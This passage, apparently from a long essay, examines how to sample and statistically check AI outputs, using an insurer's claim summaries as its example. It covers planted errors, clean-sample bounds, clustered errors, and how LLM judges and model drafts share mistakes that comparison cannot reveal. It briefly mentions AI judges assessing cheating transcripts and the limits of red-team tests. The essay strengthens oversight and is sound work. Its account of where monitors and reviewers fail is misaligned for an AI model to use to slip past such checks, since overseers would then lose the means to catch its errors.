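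Wolfe and colleagues had tested a similar idea with simulated baggage. People searched for rare guns and knives, and halfway through they saw a burst of bags, half of which contained a weapon, with feedback after each bag. After the burst, they found more of the rare weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this was the only one of Wolfe's seven remedies that worked. Making people respond more slowly or search in pairs did not help. But the bursts also increased false alarms, so part of the gain probably came from people being more willing to flag a bag.

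Becker and colleagues got a cleaner result with letters. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T. In another round, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback. Some students got these in a single burst, half with a T, and others got them scattered among the real trials, all with a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts than without the extra trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

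Further experiments suggest that the students benefited because targets seemed more common, and that feedback was not essential. But when students had to look for both T and O, planting mostly one letter helped them find mainly that letter. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at shapes resembling the planted target but did not inspect more items overall.

An insurer that plants only wrong repair bills may therefore train its reviewers to check repair bills but not to notice missing exclusions. It would have to plant the kinds of errors its model makes, and it may not know all of them. The scattered trials also raised the share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%. To match that, the insurer would need to add 200 wrong summaries to its 1,000 real ones, pay someone to read them, and make sure none reached a claimant. Fewer might be enough, but a second reader could be a better use of the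 money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram.

Planted errors let managers see when reviewers' attention is slipping. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study of 22 screeners in which one group worked for 20 minutes and another worked for up to an hour but could take breaks when they wanted. Both groups caught about the same share of planted threats. Detection fell over time only when the bags came through quickly.

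## What a reviewed batch says about the outputs nobody read

By planting errors, managers can measure how many mistakes their reviewers catch, but only in the summaries the reviewers read. Suppose the insurer now summarises 20,000 claims a month and can check only 300 of the summaries. Those 300 are a guide to the other 19,700 only if the sample is representative, which is the last premise of the argument for side-by-side review.

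AI companies read a much smaller share of their own models' work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of these, or at most 0.0001% of the agents' activity. Those 50 are not a random sample of that activity, because they come from the flagged transcripts.

### Random samples and targeted ones

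Auditors rarely read every invoice either. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) and the FRC's British edition, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), both define audit sampling as checking only some of the items, chosen so that every item has a chance of selection. An auditor can use a random number generator, or take every fiftieth item from a random starting point. The auditor can also pick items without any system while trying to avoid bias, but then can't use probability theory to interpret the result.

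Auditors also look at some items because they are large or suspicious. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard for audits of US public companies, has auditors examine an item if they can't justify leaving its selection to chance. Those items aren't part of the sample, and the auditor projects the sample's results only to the items the sample was drawn from.

Random and targeted samples can give very different impressions of the same work. For *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an AI agent labelled 1,220 records. The researchers checked a random 293 of them and all 35 with low-confidence labels. They removed 82% of the low-confidence labels but only about 4% of the agent's labels in general. Checking only the low-confidence records would have made the agent look much less reliable than it was. The random sample included only ten of those records, so checking it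 alone would have missed most of them.

In SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, state auditors investigate a random sample of households every month to estimate how much the state overpays and underpays. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines how to target a second kind of review, which corrects cases before the money goes out. In simulations, choosing cases by a statistical risk score cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags that pointed to a specific discrepancy. That result depends on assumptions about how well the AI would work, such as that it flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents. Even if those assumptions are right, the state still needs its random sample to measure the overall error rate.

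A reviewer can oversample the risky items and still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group by its share of the whole batch. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a check of 1,400 labels that language models had given to the tasks in a cybersecurity test. People reviewed 90 of the tasks without seeing the labels and found two labels wrong, or 2.2%. But both errors came from an oversampled group, in which 25 of 149 labels were checked. Two errors in 25 is 8%, and 8% of 149 is about 12 wrong labels, or 0.85% of the 1,400. The researchers do not treat 0.85% as an upper bound, because the groups with no observed errors may still contain some. In one such group, 40 labels were checked, and finding no errors in 40 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

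Dividing a sample badly between groups of outputs can make the estimate less accurate than a plain random sample would. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to about 8,000 exam questions, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when the checks were split equally between the groups, and by 2.46 points when they were split in proportion to group size. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points.

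### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of the summaries is wrong, a summary drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of summaries are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. In discovery sampling, an auditor chooses a sample size large enough that at least one error will almost certainly turn up if the error rate is too high to tolerate.

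The same formula gives an upper bound on the error rate after a clean sample. The bound is the rate at which a clean sample would still happen 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three in statistics, if reviewers find no errors in 300 summaries, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. In a month with 20,000 summaries, up to about 200 could still be wrong.

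The PCAOB illustrates its standard with a similar calculation. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% rate of deviations from a company's controls, and finds none in 60 items, may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations 4.6% of the time. An auditor who finds two or more deviations may conclude that the risk is too high. At a true rate of 5%, 60 items would contain two or fewer 42% of the time. The example leaves out the case of exactly one deviation. At the same true rate, a sample would contain no more than one 19% of the time, a risk that would make most auditors uneasy.

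Manufacturers use the same mathematics in acceptance sampling, where an inspector tests n items from a lot and accepts the whole lot if no more than c are defective. With n = 60 and c = 0, the inspector rarely accepts a lot with 5% defects, but also rejects 45% of lots with only 1% defects. Testing 93 items and allowing one defect gives the same protection against lots with 5% defects and rejects only 24% of those with 1%. An insurer that sent back a whole month's summaries after one error would often do so needlessly.

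The calculations so far assume an unlimited number of summaries, which makes little difference when the insurer reads only 300 of 20,000. If there were just 1,000 summaries and the insurer read 300 without finding an error, at most about eight of the 1,000 could be wrong. All eight would be among the 700 that nobody read, so the highest error rate would be 0.8% for the whole lot but 1.1% for the unread summaries. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) points out that ISO 2859-2, an international standard for such plans, controls the risk for the whole lot and not for the uninspected remainder.

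A few researchers now audit the outputs that their models excluded. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) checked 207 of the records that a model had excluded from their literature review and found one that belonged in it. At that rate, about nine of the 1,860 excluded records would belong in the review. But the 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.01% to 2.66%, so there could be as many as 49.

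A sample with no errors is least informative about rare errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that test whether a model will produce harmful text. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in every thousand prompts would still have a 59% chance of giving none on the test.

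Long outputs raise the same problem within a single text. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) built texts of 10 to 80 factual claims from two collections of claims with known answers. Half the texts were sound, and the others contained a few false or unsupported claims. A simulated reviewer checked a few claims at random and passed the text if all of them held up. When the unsound texts had two bad claims each and the reviewer checked five claims per text, 22% of the unsound 10-claim texts passed, compared with 88% of the unsound 80-claim texts. Of the texts that passed, 82% were sound at 10 claims but only 53% at 80, barely above the 50% that were sound before any review. For a pass to be right 80% of the time, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80.

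Bańka and Chudziak's simulated reviewer never makes a mistake. A reviewer who caught only 44% of the bad claims would pass about 60% of the unsound ten-claim texts, and only 62% of the texts that passed would be sound.

### When reviewers miss errors

The PCAOB's standard recognises that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to notice a misstatement in a document. But it assumes that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible, and its worked table leaves the risk out. (An amended version of the relevant paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026.) That assumption is much too optimistic for people who check AI outputs if they miss around half the errors, as the teaching experts did.

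If a share p of summaries contain errors and the reviewer catches a share H of those, the probability that a given summary is wrong and gets caught is Hp. The chance of finding nothing in n summaries rises to (1 − Hp)^n, and the upper bound on the error rate becomes 3/(nH). For 300 summaries and a hit rate of 44%, that bound is about 2.3%, compared with 1% if the reviewer caught every error. In PCAOB's example, a reviewer with this hit rate would find nothing in 60 items 26% of the time if the true error rate were 5%, and would need to check 135 items to bring that chance back under 5%.

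Reviewers also raise false alarms, so a sample rarely comes back without flags. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, they would flag about 30 of 300 correct summaries. The 2.3% bound therefore applies only if somebody checks every flag against the claim file and finds no real errors.

An insurer that skips the second check can correct the flag rate instead. With a hit rate of H and a false-alarm rate of F, the flag rate is Hp + F(1 − p). Solving for p gives

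p = (flag rate − F) / (H − F)

The claims reviewer flagged 134 of 1,000 summaries, or 13.4%, so the estimate is (0.134 − 0.10) / (0.44 − 0.10), or 10%, which is correct. But dividing by 0.34 also roughly triples the sampling error. In a sample of 300, the estimate would be 10% give or take 11 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points for a perfect reviewer. The calculation assumes the insurer knows H and F exactly.

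Choi and colleagues applied this correction to LLM judges. They found that once people had checked enough of a judge's verdicts to measure its error rates, using the judge saved human work in only 6 of 56 judge-model pairings on one test and in none on another. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human checks as having people check a sample of the answers directly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers are right, so a judge can score well by accepting nearly all of them.

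Measuring the hit rate also takes a lot of reading. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) describes a search of 45,004 documents for those relevant to a legal case. An expert read a random 1,000 and found 73 relevant ones. People working through the documents in an order set by a machine-learning tool had found 64% of these 73, and a generative AI tool had found 88%. Because these percentages are based on only 73 documents, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 52 to 75% and 78 to 94%.

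Planting errors takes less work, but the errors may be too easy to catch. In *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), two LLM judges rejected all 90 records with planted defects. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate for such defects is about 3%. However, the defects were clear-cut, and the two judges gave the same label to only 86 of 100 randomly chosen records.

An average hit rate can also hide errors that a reviewer never catches. Suppose the claims reviewer catches every wrong date but no missing exclusions, for an average of 44%. If the reviewer then finds no errors in 300 summaries, that limits the rate of wrong dates to about 1% but puts no limit on missing exclusions. A second reading won't help if it misses the same errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten verdicts from one model on the same answer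 were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

### Why similar outputs count for less

The formulas so far also assume that the insurer draws each summary independently. If it instead draws whole batches of similar summaries, such as ten burst-pipe claims from one week, the errors may cluster within batches. The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly they cluster. If 1% of summaries are wrong and ρ = 0.3, a summary in the same batch as a wrong one has about a 31% chance of being wrong too.

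Score each summary 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and write σ² for the variance of one score. For m independent summaries, the variance of the total is mσ². If they are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a further ρσ². The total variance is then

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of summaries by it gives the number of independent summaries that would be equally informative. For batches of ten with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 300 summaries are as informative as about 81 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3.7%, or about 8.4% for a reviewer who catches 44% of errors.

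Measured values of ρ for AI outputs vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The value of ρ was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers counted as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions based on each rule. Its ρ was about 0.9, so roughly 5,000 questions counted as about 130 independent ones.

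Even a company's published results can omit the rate that matters to users, which is the share of responses that are bad. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of bad ones.

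Kaur also warns that putting the reduced sample size into the formula for a clean sample is only a rough shortcut. The design effect describes how much an average varies, which isn't quite the same as how often a sample contains no errors. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which gives each batch its own error rate and varies those rates enough to produce the right ρ. The table applies both methods to 300 clean summaries.

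| Errors | Reviewer | Shortcut | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Catches all | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Independent | Catches 44% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Clustered | Catches all | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Clustered | Catches 44%, each miss independent | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Clustered | Catches 44%, misses all or none in a batch | 8.4% | 5.5% |

The 8.4% bound is therefore cautious. It applies the full correlation to the errors the reviewer catches, which is right only if the reviewer's misses also cluster. If the reviewer misses each error independently, a batch with several errors gives them several chances to notice a problem. The beta-binomial figures aren't exact either, because errors can cluster in other ways. If the model makes all its mistakes in a few batches and gets about a third of the summaries in those batches wrong, the bound for a perfect reviewer is 3.1% instead of 2.3%.

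### Drawing tasks at random, then comparing

Comparison works best when outputs are alike, but reviewers learn most about the outputs they haven't read from a sample whose items have little in common. IAASA warns auditors against choosing a block of adjacent items because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other and differ from those elsewhere. A batch of ten burst-pipe claims from one week would be easy to compare but would mainly represent burst-pipe claims from that week.

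When the reviewer is comparing summaries of different claims, the insurer can avoid the conflict by drawing 300 claims at random from the 20,000 before sorting them into batches by type of claim. The reviewer still sees ten burst-pipe claims together, but the insurer has drawn each one independently, so there is no design effect.

Sorting can't help if the reviewer needs to see several drafts of the same claim, such as two that disagree about the repair bill. The insurer then needs a two-stage sample, with k claims drawn at random and m drafts of each. The variance of the estimated error rate is

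σ² × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km)]

More drafts shrink only the second term. With ρ = 0.3, drafts for thirty claims can never count as more than 100 independent summaries, however many the reviewer reads.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this kind of calculation on real results. A small language model answered maths problems made by varying the details in a set of templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of its score between samples was 2.65 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.24 points, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was only about 0.03. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

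An insurer can estimate its own ρ from a pilot. Qiu used 15 of the original questions behind the templates to predict that concentrating the problems would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured figure for the other questions was 3.52. The simple design effect gave only 2.77 because it did not account for the templates coming from a small pool.

Suppose the insurer can pay for 300 readings, ρ between drafts of the same claim is 0.3, and the reviewer finds no errors. The table uses the shortcut. Its last column shows how many errors the reviewer would have to catch for each plan to give as low a bound as reading 300 separate claims.

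| Claims | Drafts of each | Counts as | Upper bound if reviewer catches 44% | Hit rate needed to match first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.3% | 44% |
| 150 | 2 | 231 | 3.0% | 57% |
| 100 | 3 | 188 | 3.6% | 70% |
| 60 | 5 | 136 | 5.0% | 97% |
| 30 | 10 | 81 | 8.4% | Impossible |

Seeing two drafts would have to raise the hit rate from 44% to 57% to be worthwhile for this purpose. The required rate is lower under the beta-binomial model. If the reviewer misses either all the wrong drafts of a claim or none of them, it is 52% for two drafts, 59% for three and 72% for five, but ten drafts still can't match 300 separate claims. Even the eight-point rise needed for two drafts is large, given that seeing other faces improved witnesses' judgement by the equivalent of about three points.

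Saving time could make up some of the difference. Translators who saw three translations at once spent 31% less time on each. If claims reviewers saved as much, they could read three drafts for each of 145 claims in the time it takes to read 300 separate summaries. Those drafts would count as 272 separate summaries, and by the shortcut the hit rate would have to rise only to 49%. However, the translators marked about a fifth fewer errors, so the hit rate might fall instead.

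The table also counts every draft, which makes sense for measuring how often the insurer's model makes mistakes. But only one draft per claim goes into use, so to estimate the error rate of the summaries people will rely on, the insurer should count one draft per claim. A batch of 100 claims with three drafts each would then count as 100 summaries. The reviewer can still use the other two drafts of each claim for comparison.

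Whichever plan the insurer chooses, it has to settle the rules before anyone sees the results. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) makes this a condition of its guarantees for sampled audits. If a manager sees two errors in the theft claims, decides that theft claims are unusual and draws another sample without them, the manager can no longer use the rule of three for the whole 20,000. The bound also covers only the kind of summaries the insurer sampled, so it stops holding when the company switches to a new model or starts insuring boats.

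## Errors shared by the whole batch

A model that gets one draft of a claim wrong tends to get the other drafts of it wrong too, so several drafts of one claim are a poor guide to the claims nobody read. Shared errors also make the drafts less useful for checking each other, because side-by-side review relies on most drafts being right, so that a wrong one usually appears next to a correct one. If every draft contains the same wrong repair bill, comparing them won't reveal the error.

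### Pairs with no correct draft

Suppose again that 10% of the insurer's summaries are wrong and that its model writes two drafts for each claim. If the errors are independent, both drafts are wrong for only 1% of claims. For two sources with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

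P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each draft has a 10% error rate and ρ = 0.6, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%, of pairs. Exactly one is wrong in 2 × (10% − 6.4%), or 7.2%, of pairs. The last column of the table assumes that the insurer uses whichever draft its reviewer prefers and that the reviewer has a d′ of 1.13.

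| ρ | Both right | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong | Of pairs with an error, share with no correct draft | Wrong summaries used, per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 18.0% | 1.0% | 5% | 48 |
| 0.3 | 83.7% | 12.6% | 3.7% | 23% | 64 |
| 0.6 | 86.4% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 47% | 79 |
| 0.9 | 89.1% | 1.8% | 9.1% | 83% | 95 |

When the correlation between two drafts' errors (ρ) is 0.6, both drafts are wrong in nearly half the pairs that contain an error. Choosing between two drafts removes about half the errors if they are independent, but only about a fifth at this correlation.

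### Wrong together and wrong in the same way

Two drafts can both be wrong without making the same mistake. If the true repair bill is £4,800 and the drafts give £8,400 and £5,800, the reviewer can see the conflict and look up the right figure in the claim file. If both give £8,400, comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The error correlation doesn't distinguish these cases, so the insurer also needs to know how often two wrong drafts match.

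Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that an older measure, error consistency, has the same blind spot. It gives a perfect score to two models that are always wrong, even if they never give the same wrong answer. Their own measure, CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

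Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree on 81% by both being right, and on another 0.3% by picking the same wrong option. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.46. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also registers near misses.)

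In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine LLM judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the label that most of 100 people had chosen. The published figures imply that the judges all picked the same wrong label on 29 of the 51, so comparing their verdicts would not have revealed the error. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, which would have warned anyone who compared the verdicts.

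*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that 37 models all got wrong. On some, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, while on others their choices were spread almost as widely as random guesses.

Multiple-choice tests may overstate how often two summaries would give the same wrong figure, because the tests offer only a few wrong answers. A summary can misstate a repair bill in thousands of ways, so two unrelated misreadings would rarely produce the same number. But two drafts that both leave out a detail, such as a slow leak, always match on that point, because there is only one way to omit it.

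### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Engineers compared program outputs to find errors long before language models existed. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the right answers. That assumption is safe only if separately written programs rarely make the same mistake.

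In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and did not discuss the project. Once a program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a program they trusted.

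Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. Judging from the published test statistic, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs if the programs had failed independently. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes shared faults partly to ambiguous specifications. But Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment, and they thought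 none of the shared faults they describe came from ambiguity.

Errors may be shared because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or because testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Side-by-side review could have a similar effect to testing on AI outputs. As reviewers resolve the conflicts between drafts, shared errors will make up more of the errors that remain.

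Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. Forty-eight programs, written in three programming languages with models from several developers, passed the initial tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

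The researchers also combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that redundancy is useful even when errors are correlated. However, much of that gain comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting works well when only one of the three programs is wrong, but fails when two have the same fault.

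### How often AI models make the same mistake

The easiest way to get several drafts is to ask the same model again, but the model may repeat its mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if a model's preferred answer is wrong and 15 further attempts all give an answer with the same meaning. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

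Tan and colleagues also tested a common method of detecting errors, which measures how much a model's attempts differ in meaning. When the errors varied, the method rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 82 to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, it did so only 36 to 54% of the time, which is about chance. This follows almost from the definition, since the method relies on differences between attempts and these errors stay the same. More worryingly, making the models larger didn't reduce these errors, although the models date from 2024.

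*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 attempts per question, 265,000 in all. In one set of results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the attempts were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company matched more often. More accurate models did too, even after the study accounted for company and size.

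Using random choice as the baseline can overstate how much models have in common, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and unrelated models might choose the same one. But matching wrong answers mislead a reviewer whatever the reason for the match. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. When they grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared only models from different developers, the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

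LLM judges still appear to share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

Even the mistakes an AI judge makes most confidently can be ones that other judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how three LLM judges ruled on the 84 items that another AI judge had got wrong with the most confidence. The LLM judges made the same mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121.

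### When the odd one out is right

The insurer can't work out from the correlation between pairs how often every draft in a larger batch is wrong. Suppose the model writes three drafts for each of 1,000 claims. In both columns of this table, each draft is wrong for 100 claims, and ρ is 0.3 for every pair.

| Claims in which | Errors shared by all three drafts | Errors shared by two drafts |
|---|---|---|
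| All three are right | 774 | 811 |
| One is wrong | 189 | 78 |
| Two are wrong | 0 | 111 |
| All three are wrong | 37 | 0 |

In the first column, a draft that disagrees with the other two is always wrong. A reviewer who follows the majority still approves 37 wrong summaries, which comparison cannot reveal because all three drafts share the error. In the second column, every claim has at least one correct draft. But if the two wrong drafts match each other, the draft that disagrees is right for 111 claims and wrong for 78. Following the majority then produces 111 wrong summaries, more than using a single draft would.

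*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models in a group are wrong on the same question. Anyone who can only choose among the models' answers will be wrong at least that often. The paper also measures this rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. On science questions that required a written answer, they all failed together 12.7% of the time.

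*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted a correct model.

### Why agreement looks like confirmation

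Comparison helps partly because people stop paying attention to what the outputs have in common. A witness who sees six young men in a line-up ignores their age, and the AI judges in TRACE described cheating better when more of the other transcripts were honest. The shared features in those cases are mostly harmless, but reviewers can overlook a shared error in the same way. If four of five drafts leave out the slow leak, the omission looks normal, and the reviewer may suspect the one draft that mentions the leak. Agreement can also lead people to abandon a correct answer, as it did in the experiment on Nobel prizes.

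Matching drafts are still some evidence that a figure is right. Suppose that ρ is 0.6 and that two wrong drafts make the same mistake 60% of the time. Both drafts are right for 86.4% of claims, and both make the same mistake for 3.8%. A matching pair is therefore wrong 4.3% of the time, compared with 10% for a single draft. If errors were independent and only one in ten pairs of wrong drafts matched, a matching pair would be wrong about 0.1% of the time, so a reviewer who assumes this could greatly underestimate the risk.

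Under the same assumptions, the insurer could open the claim file whenever its two drafts conflict. It would open about 98 files per 1,000 claims and correct 62 of the 100 wrong summaries, provided the reviewer noticed every conflict and resolved it correctly. The original reviewer caught 44 errors and raised 134 flags, so this method would catch more errors with fewer checks. The other 38 errors would go through because both drafts would contain the same error.

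### Seven errors that no system found

A shared error can also be something every reviewer overlooks. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. Another language model compared the comments from these models and tools with the list of planted errors.

The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Because different systems caught different errors, the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times, however, uncovered no additional errors.

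All eleven systems in the published results missed the same seven errors. If they had missed errors independently, at their individual rates, the chance of all eleven missing any given error would have been about one in 6,500. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. One paper, for example, lost its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with its disclosures about registering the study in advance. Someone comparing the eleven reviews side by side would find plenty of disagreements, but nothing to suggest that these details were missing.

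The share of omissions among the missed errors may not be typical, because Litvak's first set of planted errors was too easy and he made the test harder partly by deleting text. He also didn't measure false alarms. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates and possibly valid criticisms of the original research. Pooling the reviews catches more errors, but it means reading about 364 comments per paper.

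### Proving shared errors without an answer key

Researchers usually need the right answers to measure shared errors, but Gorbett and colleagues show how to prove that some exist without them. They ask two models to judge a claim and its logical complement separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is.

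The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one. The actual rate at which both models accept a false claim can't be lower than this, but it can be higher, because both may accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as two correct verdicts. In the researchers' example, both models accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The floor is therefore 6%, and the other four errors go undetected.

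An insurer could ask two LLM judges whether a repair bill was above £6,000, and separately whether it was £6,000 or less. If both judges answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both misread £4,800 as £8,400, they will answer consistently and the test will miss the error.

The researchers tested 15 open models. On three of their datasets, when two models accepted the same claim, it was false 8 to 37% of the time, but the provable floor was only 2 to 11%. These figures are adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes too often, which would otherwise make contradictions more common. A low floor could therefore mean that the models share few errors or that they are wrong in consistent ways. The pairs also need careful wording. "The pipe burst on 3 March" and "the pipe had been leaking for months" can both be true, so a judge that accepts both may be right.

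Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the internal activity of both models to find false claims that both had accepted. It did no better than a detector trained only on the more informative model. Using a more accurate detector on one model helped more than combining the activity of both.

### Adding a trusted answer or a different source

Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because they had a program they trusted. It had already run on several million test cases, and people had reviewed its code in detail. An insurer could likewise place a summary that somebody has checked against the claim file beside the AI drafts for the same claim. A wrong repair bill will then show up even when all the drafts agree. But that claim no longer needs an AI summary, so this is mainly a way to test the model or the reviewers.

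A checked summary of a different claim is more practical for everyday review. Seeing that a complete summary mentions possible exclusions makes the reviewer more likely to notice when that line is missing, but the reviewer can't use the checked summary to work out what the repair bill should be.

Using an AI-written answer as the reference brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues used several models' answers this way and found that each model overrated less accurate models, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking a model used as a judge against known answers for each model it assesses.

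Another option, with some support from Tan and colleagues, is to get the second draft from a different model. On questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error, they found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This measure is strict, though, because it would not count a second model that made the same mistake in most of its attempts.

Models from different developers can still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The researchers also replaced a single judge with several two-stage systems. The result improved by 10 points with the system whose errors overlapped least with the judge's, and by 3 points with the one whose errors overlapped most. They tested only six combinations, but the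 pattern suggests choosing a second model whose measured errors overlap little with the first's.

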